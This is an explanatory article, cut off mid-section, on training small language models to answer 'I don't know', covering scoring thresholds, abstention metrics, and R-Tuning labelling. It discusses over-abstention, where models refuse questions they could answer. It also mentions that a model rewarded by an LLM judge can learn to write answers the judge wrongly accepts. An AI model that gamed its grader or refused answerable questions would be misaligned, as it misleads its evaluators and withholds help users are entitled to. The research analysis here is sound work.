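# Training Small Language Models to Say "I Don't Know"

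## Why small models guess and what abstention training changes

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and small models have far fewer. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) sets the cutoff at 10 billion. Small models run on phones and other modest devices, often where nobody checks the output before someone relies on it. Their answers about obscure people or minor towns are as fluent as their answers to everyday questions, but frequently wrong. Abstention training tries to teach the model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

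### What a small model lacks

A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its own parameters, without looking anything up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, so one with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. The paper estimates that this is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. In practice, a model of that size still has far too little room for everything, because the figure assumes favourable training, the same parameters also have to carry grammar and reasoning, and the web holds a great deal besides encyclopaedias.

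Arbitrary facts take up a model's capacity because they can't be inferred from other facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. A model may be able to infer that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right one of roughly 500 candidates takes about 9 more bits of information, which reasoning can't supply. Li put questions of graded obscurity to 93 models with public parameters, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found no significant gain in factual accuracy over time at a given size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning.

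The shortage is worst for rare facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the references automatically. Model size and the amount of literature on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. The researchers suggest that stored facts interfere with each other. On this account, a network with more facts than dimensions stores them in overlapping directions, so it recalls each fact mixed with traces of others. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal and extra parameters reduce the noise, so small models have the most trouble with rare facts. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The smallest models filled in a template with invented details rather than garbling real references. Even Qwen3-8B,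 with 8 billion parameters, scored only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Yet models of every size failed direct questions about facts they had supplied when given the passage. Researchers call a question "unknown" to a model when the model fails it under a stated test, so "unknown" facts include some that the model has stored but cannot recall on that test.

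### From missing fact to confident answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. A wrong answer given as if it were known is called a hallucination, and experiments on abstention generally count every attempted answer that the grader marks incorrect as one. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, and a small model lacks the answers to far more questions.

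The habit of guessing starts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when the network adjusts its parameters to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled true or false, so the network has only examples of fluent writing to imitate. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. OpenAI compares predicting such facts to working out a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no classifier could learn to do.

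Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates. In their simplified setting, each question has one arbitrary answer, and the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. The model's hallucination rate is then at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The bound holds at any model size, but a small model also makes errors on facts that appeared repeatedly and that it still failed to learn.

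Abstention training takes place after pretraining, when developers refine the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the responses they want, which makes those responses more likely. To teach abstention, they replace the answer with "I don't know" on questions the model gets wrong. Reinforcement learning instead uses responses that the model generates itself. A grader or scoring rule gives each response a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question.

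### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks used to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses and no chance if it says "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they surveyed, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors.

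Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers.

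None of this shows that leaderboards caused any particular model's hallucinations. The proof concerns an ideal test-taker, and the survey establishes only that the incentive exists. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a developer who uses accuracy as the reward gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score, and every lucky guess makes the model more likely to guess again.

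### The answer threshold

The obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, then answering earns on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

Abstaining earns exactly 0, so answering pays only when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, which is to say when

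*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. With a penalty of *L* = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With *L* = 4, the threshold is 4/5. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when *L* = 1, so the model should give it. When *L* = 4, the same answer earns an average of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 point, so the model should abstain. Setting *L* = 0 makes the score plain accuracy, with a threshold of zero.

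C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the form now common in machine learning, where the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct classification and *c* for a rejection. The system should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. The two versions agree because, if the points are rescaled so that the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the penalty for abstaining is 1/(1 + *L*), and 1 − *c* becomes *L*/(1 + *L*).

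A designer can also choose the threshold first and set the penalty to match. If the model should answer only above probability *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives 3 for a threshold of 0.75. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for this case; the 2026 paper has 3.) The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up load limit for an elevator.

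Applied to the SimpleQA results, the penalty reverses the ranking. The scores are points per 100 questions:

| Model | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | −56.2 | −286.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | −4.8 | −67.2 |
| Any model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that a model that declines every question outscores both of the others once wrong answers carry more than a small penalty. A small model facing rare facts would gain even more by refusing everything. The threshold describes how an ideal decision-maker would respond to the penalty, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under certain conditions reinforcement learning with the same penalty drifts towards refusing every question.

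### Not every refusal is an admission of ignorance

Chatbots decline questions for several reasons, though the refusals can be worded similarly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, groups the reasons by whether they come from the question, human values or the model. The question may be ambiguous, lack context or ask for something no one could know. Answering may conflict with human values, as when someone requests dangerous instructions. Or the model may lack a fact that others know.

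Abstention training for small models concerns missing knowledge, so the correct response depends on which model is answering. A model should give Kalai's birthday if it has stored the date and abstain otherwise, so a list of questions to refuse that was drawn up for one model can be wrong for another. In contrast, a request for dangerous instructions is dangerous whichever model receives it, and a question that nobody can answer is unanswerable for every model. A model's record of refusing harmful requests therefore reveals little about whether it can tell which facts it has.

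### What the training has to get right

Training a model to say "I don't know" adds no facts to it. At best, the training replaces wrong answers with abstentions and leaves the right ones alone. At worst, it makes the model refuse more often regardless of the question. Both reduce errors, so both can look like progress. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and gets 20 right. If training makes it decline exactly the 80 it would have got wrong, it gives 20 right answers and no wrong ones. If training makes it decline 80 at random, about 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones remain. Errors have still fallen by about four fifths, but the model is no better at telling which questions it can answer, and about 16 right answers are lost. Declining questions that the model could have answered correctly is called over-abstention. The central question about abstention training is whether it mostly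 removes errors or mostly produces over-abstention, which depends on how well the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

Some models can withhold answers selectively to a useful degree. Kalai and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini with an instruction to make its best guess whenever unsure. It then answered nearly all the questions and got 21.8% of the full set right, up from 16.0% without the instruction. If the instruction changed little else, only about one in eleven of the answers it had earlier withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it had given. But OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-5-mini, and the result does not show that a model with a few billion parameters could match it.

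OpenAI argues that small models may have an advantage in abstaining. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in it, while a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. The argument works for a whole missing language, which is easy to detect, but is weaker for rare facts. A small model's training data contains thousands of questions about birthdays and founding years, so an unfamiliar name may be the only sign that the model lacks the answer to a new one.

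Simply offering small models an "I don't know" option reduces errors only slightly. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal added one to multiple-choice questions for four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average error rate fell from 40.25% to 38%. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another choice. This instability suggests that the model's uncertainty was detectable, but it rarely led the model to abstain. Abstention training aims to make the model abstain when it is uncertain.

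Most published experiments on abstention training use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fewer use models with 1.5 to 4 billion; Che and colleagues did most of their language-model work at 1.5 billion, with one run at 7 billion. Results from larger models may not apply to smaller ones. By Calderon and colleagues' measure, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of a set of Wikipedia facts. Such a model should decline most questions about those facts, so training has to teach it to refuse often without losing the few correct answers it can give.

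## Choosing a measure of success

A model that can abstain answers a share *T* of questions correctly, abstains on a share *U* and answers a share *F* wrongly, so *T* + *U* + *F* = 1. Researchers combine these shares into many different measures, and the choice matters because several popular ones improve when a model abstains more often, whether or not it abstains on the right questions.

### The common measures

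Accuracy is *T*, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness is *T* − *F*, where *F* is the share it answers wrongly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines truthfulness with an adjustable weight for each outcome. By default, a correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention adds nothing, which is the same as the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of *L* = 1.

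Coverage is the share of questions that the model attempts, 1 − *U*. Risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, *F*/(*T* + *F*). The Rely score, which Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, adopt from *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), is

(1 − *U*)(1 − *F*) + *U* × *T*.

This measure is a weighted average of 1 − *F*, the share of questions the model does not answer wrongly, and *T*, its accuracy. The more questions the model answers, the more weight falls on avoiding errors and the less on accuracy.

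Suppose a small model answers every one of 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. After abstention training, it answers 400 of them and gets 240 right. The table compares the two results and adds the average result of withholding 600 of the original model's answers at random.

| Measure | Formula | Before training | 600 answers withheld at random | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / abstained / wrong | | 300 / 0 / 700 | 120 / 600 / 280 | 240 / 600 / 160 |
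| Accuracy | *T* | 30% | 12% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate, over all questions | *F* | 70% | 28% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate, over questions not answered correctly | *F*/(1 − *T*) | 100% | 32% | 21% |
| Truthfulness | *T* − *F* | −0.40 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Rely | (1 − *U*)(1 − *F*) + *UT* | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Coverage | 1 − *U* | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Risk | *F*/(*T* + *F*) | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Random withholding improves both hallucination rates, truthfulness and Rely, even though it takes no account of which answers are wrong. Risk stays at 70%.

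### Two hallucination rates

The table has two hallucination rates because researchers use the same name for different things. Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues divide the wrong answers by all the questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on professional and academic subjects, divide them only by the questions that the model did not answer correctly. For the trained model above, the same 160 wrong answers give 160/1,000 = 16% by one definition and 160/760 = 21% by the other. (AA-Omniscience also has a "partially correct" grade, for responses such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. These responses go into the denominator but don't count as wrong.)

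The gap is wider for models that rarely abstain. If every answer is either right or wrong, a model that never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100% under the AA-Omniscience definition, however much it knows. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the trained model learned the answers to 200 of the questions it had declined, it would have 440 right answers, 400 abstentions and still 160 wrong answers, and its rate would rise from 21% to 29%.

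The share of all questions is closer to what a user experiences, while the AA-Omniscience rate measures how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the right one. Figures from the two kinds of study can't be compared with each other.

### What a single score hides

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first model has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

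Any score over all questions has to assign a value to abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate over all questions counts it the same as a correct one, and truthfulness counts it as halfway between. Two models that abstain at different rates can therefore get different scores even if their decisions are equally good. Scoring only the attempted answers avoids this problem but ignores how many questions the model declined, so a model could get a perfect score by answering a single easy question.

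Small models in particular can raise their truthfulness score by refusing at random. A model tested on rare facts is usually wrong more often than right, so its truthfulness is negative, and withholding any random selection of its answers raises the score towards zero. The headline score in AA-Omniscience, which is truthfulness multiplied by 100, has the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on everything would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 they tested.

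The Rely score penalises total refusal, since a model that abstains on everything gets 0. But it still rewards some random refusal. If a model answers everything with accuracy *T*₀ and someone withholds a share *u* of its answers at random, the Rely score becomes

(1 − *u*)(*T*₀ + *u*),

which is highest at *u* = (1 − *T*₀)/2. For the model with 30% accuracy, withholding 35% of its answers at random lifts the score from 0.30 to 0.42. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, give the extreme case, a test made up entirely of questions that the model can't answer. Abstaining on all of them is the ideal response and scores 0. Abstaining on half and inventing answers to the rest scores 0.25.

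### Comparing models at the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping coverage and risk separate and comparing methods only at the same coverage, meaning that they answer the same share of the questions. The approach comes from earlier work on classifiers that could reject an input. The evaluator gives each of the untrained model's answers a confidence score, such as the average log-probability that the model assigned to the answer's words, and then withholds the least confident answers. Withholding more answers lowers coverage, and plotting the risk at every level of coverage produces a risk–coverage curve. A lower curve is better, and researchers often summarise it by the area underneath, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage.

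An abstention-trained model itself determines when to answer, so it normally appears on this graph as a single point. The fair comparison is with the height of the curve directly above or below that point, where coverage is the same. Matching coverage matters because it varies widely. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three question sets with Wei and colleagues' default reward, coverage ranged from about 20% to 90%.

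Two other lines help in reading the graph. Random withholding gives a flat line at the untrained model's risk, which is 70% in the invented example. Perfect withholding gives zero risk up to 30% coverage, at which point the model has given all 300 of its correct answers and any more would be wrong. At 40% coverage, even a perfect selector would include 100 wrong answers along with the 300 right ones, for a risk of 25%. The trained model's 40% risk is therefore two thirds of the way from random withholding to the best that selection alone could do.

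Beating the flat line shows only that the model can partly distinguish the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The confidence curve is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues found that the untrained model, using a good confidence score, could choose which answers to withhold about as well as the trained model.

### The random-withholding baseline

The flat line has one great advantage, which is that anyone can calculate it from a published table without running a model. Suppose the untrained model gets a share *T*₀ of questions right and *F*₀ wrong. Withholding a random share *s* of its answers loses *s* × *T*₀ correct answers and removes *s* × *F*₀ wrong ones. The number of correct answers lost per wrong answer removed is

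*sT*₀ / *sF*₀ = *T*₀ / *F*₀.

The *s* cancels, so the ratio equals the untrained model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones, *T*₀/*F*₀, however many answers are withheld. For a trained model with shares *T*₁ and *F*₁, the ratio is (*T*₀ − *T*₁)/(*F*₀ − *F*₁), which must be below *T*₀/*F*₀ for training to do better than random withholding. In the invented example, training removes 60 correct answers and 540 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.11. Random withholding would give 300/700 = 0.43.

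This check can change how a result looks. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning for abstention. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, wrong answers fell from 18.0% to 1.9%, but correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. The model lost 4.43 correct answers for each wrong answer removed, barely better than the 4.54 expected from withholding answers at random. On the same questions, reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct, abstaining and wrong responses had a ratio of 1.23. This is much better than chance, though it still means losing more correct answers than wrong ones.

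Wei and colleagues tested the same two methods on the same model with four other benchmarks. When the model had no documents to consult, R-Tuning lost 0.62 correct answers for each wrong answer removed, calculated from averages across the benchmarks. Withholding answers at random would have lost 0.60, and the reinforcement-learning method lost 0.03.

The ratio can also mislead, because it uses totals and training can change a model's answers as well as its refusals. If some wrong answers become right, the ratio improves even when the model abstains badly. It even went negative for Gao and colleagues' own method on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where Llama-3.1-8B gave more correct answers after training than before. Training can also lower accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, with no "I don't know" targets, cut Llama's average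 accuracy from 32.1% to 24.8%, so some of the correct answers that disappeared under R-Tuning may have been lost to the fine-tuning itself rather than to unnecessary refusals.

### Following each question through training

To separate these effects, an evaluator has to record what happened to each question before and after training. An and Xu divide the test questions into those that the untrained model got right, which they call known, and those it got wrong, which they call unknown. They then count the outcomes after training. Here is one way the invented model's results could break down:

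| | Correct after training | Wrong after training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions right before training | 240 | 10 | 50 |
| 700 questions wrong before training | 0 | 150 | 550 |

Over-abstention is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training but now abstains on, here 50/300, or about 17%. The model also now answers another 10 of those 300 questions wrongly, bringing the total of lost correct answers to 60, but those 10 are a different kind of failure and don't count as over-abstention.

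An and Xu calculate two F1 scores from these counts. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For answering, precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct (240/400), and recall is the share of formerly correct questions that the model still gets right (240/300). The F1 score for answering is 0.69. For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on formerly wrong questions (550/600), and recall is the share of abstentions among formerly wrong questions that the model still doesn't answer correctly (550/700). The F1 score for abstaining is 0.85. The overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores, 0.76. Unlike Rely, it never goes up when the model gives a wrong answer to an unknown question instead of abstaining.

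The random baseline is still needed. The untrained model never abstains, so it scores 0, but withholding 600 of its answers at random raises its score to about 0.45.

Labelling a question as known or unknown from a single earlier answer is also crude. A lucky guess counts as knowledge, which matters most on multiple-choice tests. If the model refuses that question after training, the refusal counts as over-abstention even though it may have been sensible. Asking the untrained model each question several times would reduce this problem. An and Xu note that the scores are suitable only for comparing a model with the same model before training, since they depend on knowing what it could answer then.

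### The Refusal Index

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to measure the quality of a model's refusals independently of how often it refuses. Their Refusal Index is the Spearman rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would answer wrongly. The index is 1 if ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

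A single response shows whether the model refused, but not how likely it was to refuse. The researchers therefore run the test in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat the questions it refused and tell it to always answer. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong.

Pan and colleagues estimate a correlation from the four counts by assuming that every question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its difficulty. They also assume that, after rescaling, the two scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model refuses when the refusal score exceeds one cutoff and is wrong when the difficulty score exceeds another. The overall refusal and error rates determine the cutoffs, which leaves *ρ* as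 the only unknown. They find the value of *ρ* that makes the four counts most likely, then convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2). Random withholding gives an index of about 0. The invented trained model would score about 0.78 if it answered 50 of its 600 refused questions correctly on the second pass.

Real models did worse, with the 16 that Pan and colleagues tested on SimpleQA scoring between 0.12 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) and 0.52 (Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku). The index was fairly steady across four prompts meant to make models more or less cautious. For five models, its standard deviation across the prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for the F-score commonly used with SimpleQA and 39% for the refusal rate. So telling a model to be careful mostly changed how often it refused and did little to improve its choice of which questions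 to refuse. The index also agreed well with a far more compute-intensive method that asked each question 100 times and measured confidence by how often the model attempted an answer.

Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models, and the researchers found no strong relationship between the index and model size. But the smallest model they tested, Gemma-3-12B, has 12 billion parameters, so they have no evidence about models below 10 billion. It was also the least stable model, with an index that varied by 23% of its mean across the prompts. The paper reports its SimpleQA score as 0.25 with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19, which can't be right because the score lies outside the interval.

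The index also doesn't measure how useful a model is. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the top score while refusing 93% of the questions and answering 2% correctly. The index is especially risky to use after abstention training, because the second pass works only if the model follows the instruction to answer. A model that training has made less likely to answer any question may keep refusing. Pan and colleagues grade any refusal in that pass as wrong, so each repeated refusal would make the original one look justified. Using the untrained model's answers to the refused questions would avoid this, but it requires assuming that training hasn't changed those answers.

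### Grading and sample size

All these measures depend on sorting responses correctly into three groups. String matching misses paraphrases, so most studies have another language model judge each response, given the question and the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against human graders on 300 responses and found 91.0% agreement. The judge rejected 25 correct answers but accepted only one response that was not correct. Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with the graders on 92.3% but had the opposite bias, accepting 21 responses that were not correct and rejecting one that was. Swapping one judge for the other would noticeably change a model's measured risk, so studies need to report the types of error as well as the agreement rate.

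If a judge also supplies the rewards during reinforcement learning, the model can learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Zhang and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, while Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B for both.

The grading rules must also define what counts as abstaining. An and Xu count an answer followed by "unsure" as an abstention. Under Zhang and colleagues' grading instructions, a wrong answer introduced with "I think" still counts as wrong. The rules must cover malformed responses as well. Zhang and colleagues excluded every question for which any compared method produced unusable output. They did so because the untrained models failed this way most often, and counting those failures as errors would have exaggerated the benefit of training.

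Finally, the test has to be large enough, and the number of questions that count toward a measure is often much smaller than the total. On 1,000 questions, the invented model's hallucination rate of 16% has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Its risk depends only on the 400 questions it attempted and has a margin of about 5 points. If it had attempted 50 questions at the same risk, the margin would be about 14 points. Rerunning the test on the same questions doesn't help much, because that averages out the randomness in the model's responses but not the luck of which questions are in the set.

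Over-abstention is the hardest of these quantities to measure on a small model, because it depends only on the questions that the model got right before training. Gemma-3-12B answered about 5% of SimpleQA correctly. At that accuracy, a set of 1,000 questions contains only about 50 that the model got right, and a measured over-abstention rate of 20% could be off by 11 points in either direction. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 such questions, or roughly 5,000 questions in all, more than SimpleQA contains.

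## Labelling unknown questions and fine-tuning on the labels

The simplest kind of abstention training is refusal-aware fine-tuning, a supervised method that uses "I don't know" as the target for questions the model gets wrong. It needs no reward or special software, and researchers usually compare newer methods with it. In small models it nearly always reduces the number of wrong answers, but it also reduces the number of right ones. How many right answers are lost depends partly on how the developer decides that a question is unknown.

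### The procedure

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, gave the method its usual form:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer. Questions with a match go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Questions in the certain set keep their reference answers as targets, while those in the uncertain set get an expression of ignorance.
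4. The developer fine-tunes the model on both sets together.

The last step uses the standard loss for language models. For a target made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the loss is

−(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | question, earlier tokens).

This formula treats "I don't know" like any other string and has no term for knowledge, so the model has to learn from the examples which kinds of question to answer that way.

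Two methods share the name R-Tuning. In their main experiments, Zhang, Diao and colleagues kept the reference answer for every question, including those the model had failed, and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. This uses all the reference answers, and the trained model gives both an answer and a statement of confidence at test time. Their appendix describes the other method, which replaces the answer with one of 16 wordings such as "It is not known." Later researchers mostly use the name for the replacement method, as do Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, whose reruns appear below.

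R-Tuning's "sure" and "unsure" labels helped the small models only slightly. Zhang, Diao and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of templated factual questions such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", OpenLLaMA-3B scored 93.2 after R-Tuning and 92.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. LLaMA-7B scored 93.6 and 93.3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, both models also gained less than one point on the subjects they had trained on.

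### How the labelling rule changes the label

Take an invented question, "In what year did the Alder Bridge open?", with the correct answer 1887. A small model answers it ten times. It says 1878 six times, 1887 twice, and 1891 and 1902 once each. Whether the question counts as unknown depends on the rule:

| Rule | Finding | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, right or wrong | Most likely 1878, which is wrong | Unknown |
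| At least half of ten answers correct | 2 of 10 correct | Unknown |
| At least one correct answer in 256 | About 51 of 256 correct | Known |
| Entropy of ten answers, compared with other questions | 1.09 | Depends on the other questions |
| At least five of ten answers agree | Six answers agree on 1878 | "Sure" for 1878, "unsure" for the rest |

The original R-Tuning procedure uses the first rule. This rule takes little compute but is noisy, since the same model would have got the question right one time in five if its answer had been sampled at random. The second rule is less noisy.

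Wei and colleagues used the third rule, which labels a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers are wrong. If each answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that *n* answers all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the Alder Bridge, with *p* = 0.2, the chance that every sampled answer is wrong is 80% for one answer, 11% for ten and practically zero for 256. With 256 answers, even a question that the model gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as known. Its training target is then the correct answer, although a model that tried to answer such questions would nearly always be wrong. The rule is especially lenient on yes/no questions, because almost any model gives the right answer at least once in 256 tries. The rule does identify facts that the model shows no sign of knowing, but the model should also decline some of the questions that the rule counts as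 known.

The entropy rule, also from Zhang, Diao and colleagues, doesn't need reference answers to decide the labels. It measures how widely the model's answers are spread, using

*u* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of answers that equal *a*. Ten identical answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.30. The researchers marked the most uncertain half of the training set as uncertain. A question's label therefore depends on which other questions are in the set, and a fixed half of the questions get the "unsure" label however good or bad the model is.

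The last rule comes from An and Xu, who group answers by meaning, so that "1887" and "It opened in 1887" count as the same answer. A separate language model checks whether two answers imply each other. The model being trained should call an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and "unsure" otherwise. Unlike the other rules, this one labels each answer instead of the whole question, and An and Xu use it as a reward in reinforcement learning rather than to write fine-tuning targets. For the Alder Bridge, it rewards the model for calling the wrong year "sure" and the right year "unsure". Agreement measures consistency, and a small model can be consistently wrong, so An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers.

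They also compared three sets of fine-tuning labels on ParaRel, using their reliability score, which combines F1 scores for answering and abstaining. For Llama-3-8B, labels based on correctness, judged against reference answers, scored 0.79, labels based on the entropy of meanings 0.77 and labels based on the entropy of answers 0.75. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.83, 0.77 and 0.70. The correctness labels scored highest on both models, at least when the test questions resembled the training questions.

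### Why the trained model refuses too much

The labelling method itself causes some over-abstention. Suppose a small model correctly answers 40 of 100 similar questions, such as the founding years of minor towns. Labelling each question by whether one answer from the model is correct gives 40 of them a year as the target and the other 60 "I don't know." If the model can't tell the 40 from the 60, it fits the training data best by giving "I don't know" a probability of 60% on every question. At test time, developers usually have a model give its most probable response, so it refuses all 100. It avoids 60 wrong answers and loses 40 right ones, the same ratio as withholding answers at random. Fine-tuning can improve on that ratio only by separating groups of questions with different accuracies, for example by refusing questions about minor towns and answering those about capitals.

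In this idealised case, the model refuses any group on which it is wrong more than half the time. The labels therefore set an answer threshold of 1/2, the same as a penalty of *L* = 1 for wrong answers. But the mix of training examples can change the threshold substantially. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer. If the model had been right on two thirds of the questions, roughly Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, a developer would have to pick each failed question eight times as often as each correct one to get that mix. The threshold would then rise to 8/9, and the model would learn to refuse groups of questions that it gets right 85% of the time.

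A small model can produce a similar imbalance unintentionally, because it fails most questions on rare facts. The original R-Tuning experiments with replaced answers include an extreme case. Before training, OpenLLaMA-3B got 21% of MMLU questions right, no better than guessing among four options. Its "known" questions were therefore mostly lucky guesses, and the labels had almost no pattern to learn. After training, the model refused most questions without having learned which ones to refuse. On subjects it had trained on, it answered only 5.8% of the questions and got 22% of those it answered right.

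The same model did much better on ParaRel, where its labels reflected real differences in knowledge. It answered 44.7% of the questions and got 82.8% of those right, compared with 60.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. If the ordinarily fine-tuned model had answered a random 44.7% of the questions, it would have got 27% of all questions right, compared with 37% for the refusal-trained model. ParaRel's fixed templates may have helped, because the model could learn that it was good at some kinds of fact, such as native languages, and bad at others.

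#### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data. One, which they call a static conflict, occurs when two nearly identical questions have opposite labels. For example, the target for "When was this town founded?" may be a year for one town and "I don't know" for another, because the model had learned only one of the dates. The model then has to predict very different targets from a small difference between the questions.

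To look for such conflicts, the researchers took each question's representation from the model's last hidden layer. This representation is a list of numbers that the model computes before choosing its next word. For each question labelled "I don't know", they found the most similar question that had kept its answer, then counted how often the cosine similarity of the two exceeded a threshold such as 0.97. Such pairs were common on both MMLU and TriviaQA.

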